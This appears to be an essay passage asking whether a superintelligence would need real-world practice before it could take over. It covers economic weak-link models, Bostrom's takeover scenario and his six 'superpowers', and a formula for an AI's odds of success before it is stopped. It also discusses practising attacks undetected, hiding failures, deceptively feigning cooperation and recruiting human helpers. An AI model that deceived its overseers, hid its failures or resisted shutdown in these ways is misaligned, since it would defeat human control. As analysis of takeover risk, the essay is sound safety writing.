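Kelly's forecast is compatible with nearly all of these dates. In his post on The Technium, he accepts that a smarter-than-human AI could emerge "on or long before 2045", and in 2008 he thought Google would probably create it. His prediction that not much would happen the next day concerns only the third part. He expects unanticipated benefits that people will take a long time to appreciate, and thinks people may one day look back and decide that the Singularity has already happened.

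His forecast is hard to prove wrong, because slow change followed by a revolution that people recognize only in hindsight fits almost any history. His claim about ageing is easier to test, because he says the work will take many generations of experiments on living organisms.

Even *AI 2027* forecasts a delay of years rather than a single day, with superintelligence arriving by about the beginning of 2028 and a largely automated economy by about 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, as much because of safety and organizational constraints as because of the need for experiments. The main disagreement is whether the delay would be about two years or several decades, and Kelly's post doesn't settle it.

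Economists have tried to describe the delay with mathematics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an economy as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Output then depends heavily on the tasks that are hardest to improve, which economists call weak links. In a simple version,

output = 1 ÷ (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + …)

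where each *s* is the initial share of one kind of task, the shares add up to 1, and each *x* is how productive people or machines have become at it. Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of tasks practically instant and free, and the rest stay as they were. Output becomes 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 times what it was. Automating a sector with a 2 per cent share, roughly that of software in the United States, raises output by only about 2 per cent.

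Farming is an example of the shift towards weak links. About 40 per cent of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are now. Machines made farming so productive that it shrank to a small share of the economy, and people spent their money on things that machines hadn't made cheap, such as medical care. AI could shrink programming's share of the economy in the same way.

The model also covers the takeoff, because research is a set of tasks too. Growth can become explosive if machines take over every research task, but if people still have to do some essential ones, those tasks hold growth back.

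In the more recent *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fit a model of this kind to American history. They find that automation makes growth accelerate, but so slowly that output is only about 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and about 19 per cent higher in 2060.

These figures depend on machines taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace, which is a poor guide if AI can do all white-collar work by 2028. The weak links would still limit the size of the gain, but they don't determine its timing. A 2.5-fold rise in output spread over thirty years adds about 3 percentage points to annual growth, which people might compare to a long boom. Over ten years it adds nearly 10 points, which no large economy at the technological frontier has ever achieved.

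Slow growth alone wouldn't support Kelly, because a weak link can also be a shortage of nurses or a planning law. He would have better evidence if a country relaxed its regulations and its growth still didn't speed up.

The forecasts differ most in the third part, and that is also where a clear answer will take longest.

| Position | Human-level AI | Takeoff | Change in the physical world | What would count against it |
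|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A case for superintelligence by 2033, at under 50 per cent in 2008 | Probably minutes to years | Fast, through nanotechnology that the AI develops | AI that matches people at nearly everything for decades without pulling far ahead |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | Exponential, with no sudden jump | Large medical gains by 2032, merger with AI by 2045 | Life expectancy that still rises slowly in the mid-2030s |
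| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Months to a few years | A largely automated economy within a few years | Research that levels off at about twice its old pace, despite better models |
| Kelly | Possibly well before 2045 | No date | Years or generations of experiments | A superintelligence that cures ageing within a year or two |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No date | Doubtful that self-improvement leads to superintelligence | Decades | AI that takes over most work in hospitals and courts within a few years |
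| Weak-link economists | No date | Explosive only if AI does every essential research task | Gradual, until machines can do the weakest links | Growth of 10 per cent a year while people still do many essential tasks |

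## Could a superintelligence become dangerous without long practice in the world?

How much experience a superintelligence needs also affects how dangerous it would be and how much warning people would get. Bostrom worries about a machine that takes control of the world against people's wishes. If it could do this by thinking alone, it might go from looking harmless to being unstoppable within a week, especially after a fast takeoff. If it had to practise first, it would make mistakes, some of which might alert people while they could still switch it off.

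Suppose each attempt to gain some dangerous ability succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure leads people to stop the machine with probability *d*. If the machine can keep trying until one or the other happens, its chance of succeeding is

P = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that a failure gets the machine stopped | Chance that the machine succeeds in the end |
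|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |

Greater intelligence should raise *s*, and it may lower *d* by helping the machine hide its failures. The time each attempt takes also matters. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a machine that nobody stops needs about 100 attempts on average. That takes less than two hours if an attempt lasts a minute, but nearly four years if it lasts two weeks. The formula is rough because a real machine would also learn from its failures.

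### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's book lists six abilities, or "cognitive superpowers", that would help an AI take over. The table adds rough estimates of how soon the AI would find out whether an attempt had worked.

| Superpower | What the machine could use it for | Time until it sees a result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself smarter | Hours to months |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals despite opposition | Often years |
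| Social manipulation | Getting people's support and escaping their control | Minutes for one person, months for a public campaign |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power, and escaping | Seconds to days |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance and space transport | Minutes on a computer, weeks or more in a laboratory |
| Economic productivity | Paying for everything else | Days to years |

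According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. A machine that hacks better than any person would not qualify if the world's security teams, with their own AI tools, could keep it out. But one ability can lead to others. A machine that is very good at AI research, for example, might give itself social skills.

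In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and the AI then does most of the work of improving itself. Next, it secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative. Finally, it acts openly. A need for practice would hinder the AI most during the secret stage, because practice in the outside world is hard to hide.

Even an AI's success can expose it. One member of the reading group worried that an AI trader could acquire a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets, or require buyers to sign on paper in person, before letting one trader become so dominant.

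### Proteins and nanotechnology

Bostrom illustrates technology research with a scenario he took from Yudkowsky, similar to the one Kelly had criticized. In it, an AI works out how proteins fold, gets an unsuspecting person to mix made-to-order proteins, and uses the resulting crude device to build increasingly advanced nanotechnology, until it can attack people everywhere at once. The AI has almost no contact with the physical world until the plan is well under way.

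Geist, who thinks Bostrom undervalues knowledge in general, objects that in this story "genius" replaces hard work and countless intermediate failures. He expects even a smarter-than-human AI to need repeated rounds of development and testing. Since he wrote that, AlphaFold has largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, and no such nanotechnology has followed. AlphaFold is far from superintelligent, so this isn't strong evidence against the scenario, but it does show that most of the work remains after that step, even though it sounds like the hardest one.

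A real attempt to build machines atom by atom supports Geist. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, describes a collaboration that began in the early 2000s to build a "nanofactory" that could assemble many kinds of object, including copies of itself. Its members, nearly all theorists, hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. They used computers to design a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The better version of the tool failed four times out of five in one set of simulations, but worked every time in a later, more advanced simulation.

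The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never got far enough to test which simulation was right. After ten months, the team had a few images of a diamond surface, too blurred to have shown whether atoms had landed in the right place. The team then switched to silicon, which was much easier to work with. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

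The physicist doubts that better theory will make such experiments unnecessary, because even approximate quantum calculations can take a supercomputer days or weeks. At the current rate of research, he expects nanofactories to take at least 60 years, if they are possible at all. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

A commenter replied that the pace of human research is irrelevant, and asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The commenter suggested that the machines could have people do the physical work or could build an automated laboratory in a year or two, and put the chance of success at about 50 per cent, but said this was a guess. The physicist answered that machines relying on people would have to work at a human pace, and that building the laboratory would also require people and probably take more than a few years.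 Some of those people might also warn others about the plan. Both think it at least 95 per cent likely that self-replicating machines more impressive than bacteria are possible, so they disagree mainly about how long the experiments would take.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the broader idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of its online supplement, accepts that a scientist in 1850 could not have guessed many of the next century's inventions. But scientists have predicted some inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them, so thought can reveal much about what is possible.

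Rockets illustrate both the strength and the weakness of this answer. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations of how a rocket could reach space, using physics that was already well known. The first satellite went up in 1957, after engineers had watched many rockets explode. A superintelligence might have needed fewer explosions, but we can't infer how many fewer from Tsiolkovsky's calculations.

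In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, fast-thinking humans outwit their slower creators, which makes fast thought look like a substitute for experiments. One critic, discussing an animated version, notes that these humans have a whole universe in which to compute and experiment with real physics, while an AI would have only the equipment people gave it until it had taken over part of the world.

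### Attacks on computers and codes

A machine can practise breaking into computers without anyone noticing. It can install a copy of a widely used program on a computer it controls and attack the copy thousands of times. In the formula above, *d* then stays close to zero until the machine attacks somebody else's system. That system may differ from the copy, so the first real attack can still fail, but by then the machine has done most of its practice.

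Recent incidents suggest that people may also be slow to stop a real attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities.

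Breaking a code can take even less contact with the world. The methods that protect online messages and payments are public, and their security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A machine can therefore look for a weakness by reasoning about published formulas.

In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The model had also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither result affected systems in use.

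A complete attack is easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the secret keys. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster, as with AES, is harder to check. Even if a computer verifies the proof, experts may have to check that the theorem describes the right problem.

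On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that keep the internet secure. Each company found the weaknesses while testing models it had not yet released. Both had reported them to the US government and plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

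This is the best example so far of mathematical thought having practical effects, since it changed the plans of governments and companies without any new observation of the physical world. It also weakens one argument from experience. The companies note that cryptographers come to trust a method because it survives repeated attempts to break it, but those attempts only show that the method is safe from attackers about as capable as the ones who tried.

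The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer standards, which rely on different mathematics. They haven't named the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much computing power an attack would take. An attacker would also need more than the mathematics, because profiting from a broken code requires intercepting messages or forging signatures, and the victims may notice.

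Still, real-world delays can hold back defenders more than an attacker. A machine could find a software weakness in days, while banks, hospitals and governments might need years to replace the affected software. If the machine kept the weakness secret, they wouldn't know they had to start. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

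### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work gives slower feedback, and a language model's advice is useful only if somebody can carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such advice helps beginners. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 without some of their usual safety filters. The participants worked alone, with no human teacher, and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that represented stages in making a virus.

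Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters had predicted 27 per cent and 12 per cent.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit from language models. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further before they failed. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average.

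The low completion rates look like good evidence that tacit knowledge matters, but the results for individual tasks are less clear. Growing cells requires clean technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the beginners grew cells with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what a written explanation leaves out. Among people with only the internet, those who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed, so intellectual capacity seems to have helped with a practical skill.

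In a genetic engineering task, the language models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. These mistakes came from faulty knowledge or reasoning rather than the participants' lack of manual skill, and more capable models should make fewer of them.

The trial doesn't show how much today's models would help, or what a determined group could do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the work easier, but eight weeks is a short time to learn it. A superintelligence also wouldn't need beginners, because it could try to hire or deceive people who already had the skills.

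### Long-range plans and persuasion

Taking over the world would probably require plans that last for years. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer, because the world is unpredictable. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another that AI runs entirely. They expect AI to be far better than people at engineering, but to have little or no advantage at leadership.

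Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from the Swedish army's tests of cognitive ability. Male doctors scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while male chief executives of large companies scored only 0.85 above it but earned three times as much. If quick processing of information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. But the comparison has the same weakness as the studies of job performance, because it covers only the narrow range of human ability.

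Their argument about training is stronger. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It completes a 10-step plan about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10), but a 100-step plan only 0.6 per cent of the time. A system that learns long-range planning this way would therefore need a huge amount of experience, and nobody can restart an election or a war the way AlphaZero could start another game after a loss. The system might need less of this experience if it also learned from history books or from shorter tasks that use the same skills.

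One reader of the essay replied that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that gives it a significant advantage, so showing that most such plans are useless isn't enough. A small advantage can also decide a conflict. In June 1944 Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the bad weather over the English Channel that German forecasters missed, and the invasion of Normandy went ahead. The Allies had better information from the Atlantic, so experience mattered too. A planner can also favor steps that help in almost any future, such as acquiring money and computers.

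Barak and Edelman are sceptical about social manipulation as well. They point out that an adult's superior intelligence is of limited use in getting a toy from a child or a bone from a dog. But fraudsters regularly talk intelligent adults out of their savings, and a machine wouldn't have to persuade everyone. If it approached a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have 100 helpers, but any of the other 999,900 could report it. Intelligence would help most here by identifying the likely helpers first.

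Barak and Edelman also argue that a hostile AI would face people who have powerful AI tools of their own. Such tools could help write software that is provably secure against many kinds of attack. This would work only if people can trust their tools and install the improvements in time. The planned changes to cryptography will test how quickly people can install such improvements.

### Experience from ordinary work

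A superintelligence might get all the practice it needs openly, through the work its owners give it. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system each negotiate 50 contracts a day, or 500,000 in total. A person who negotiates five a week for forty years completes about 10,000, which the copies would match in half an hour. The copies would learn a lot about what persuades people, and nobody would have reason to stop them, since their owners are paying for this work.

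This kind of practice works best when results come quickly. The copies could find out the same day whether a supplier had accepted a price, but they would have to wait years to learn whether a partnership had been wise. Today's language models don't learn continuously, so a developer would normally have to train a model on the records of those negotiations to turn them into lasting skill. The developer could first check what the records might teach the model. A system that updated itself continuously would remove that opportunity.

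People can also supply experience directly. A chemist who asks an AI system for advice and then describes what went wrong gives it the result of an experiment. If thousands of chemists do this, the system may learn about failures that none of them ever published. It still couldn't do the physical work itself, but the people already working with it would have much of the tacit knowledge it lacked.

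### The defenders' lack of practice

If experience is as important as Kelly and Geist believe, people's own inexperience is also a danger, because nobody has ever had to control a superintelligence. Adler's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the book's comparison with space missions. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars before a spacecraft gets there, and the Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because they had not anticipated something it encountered on arrival. They could apply what they learned to later missions, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people will not get another attempt if they lose control of a superintelligence.

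Developers can practise on weaker systems, and the Hugging Face incident presumably taught OpenAI something about noticing an attack early. How much such practice helps depends on how closely the weaker systems resemble a superintelligence. If the weaker systems hide their failures badly, catching them may not prepare developers well for a system that is better at it.
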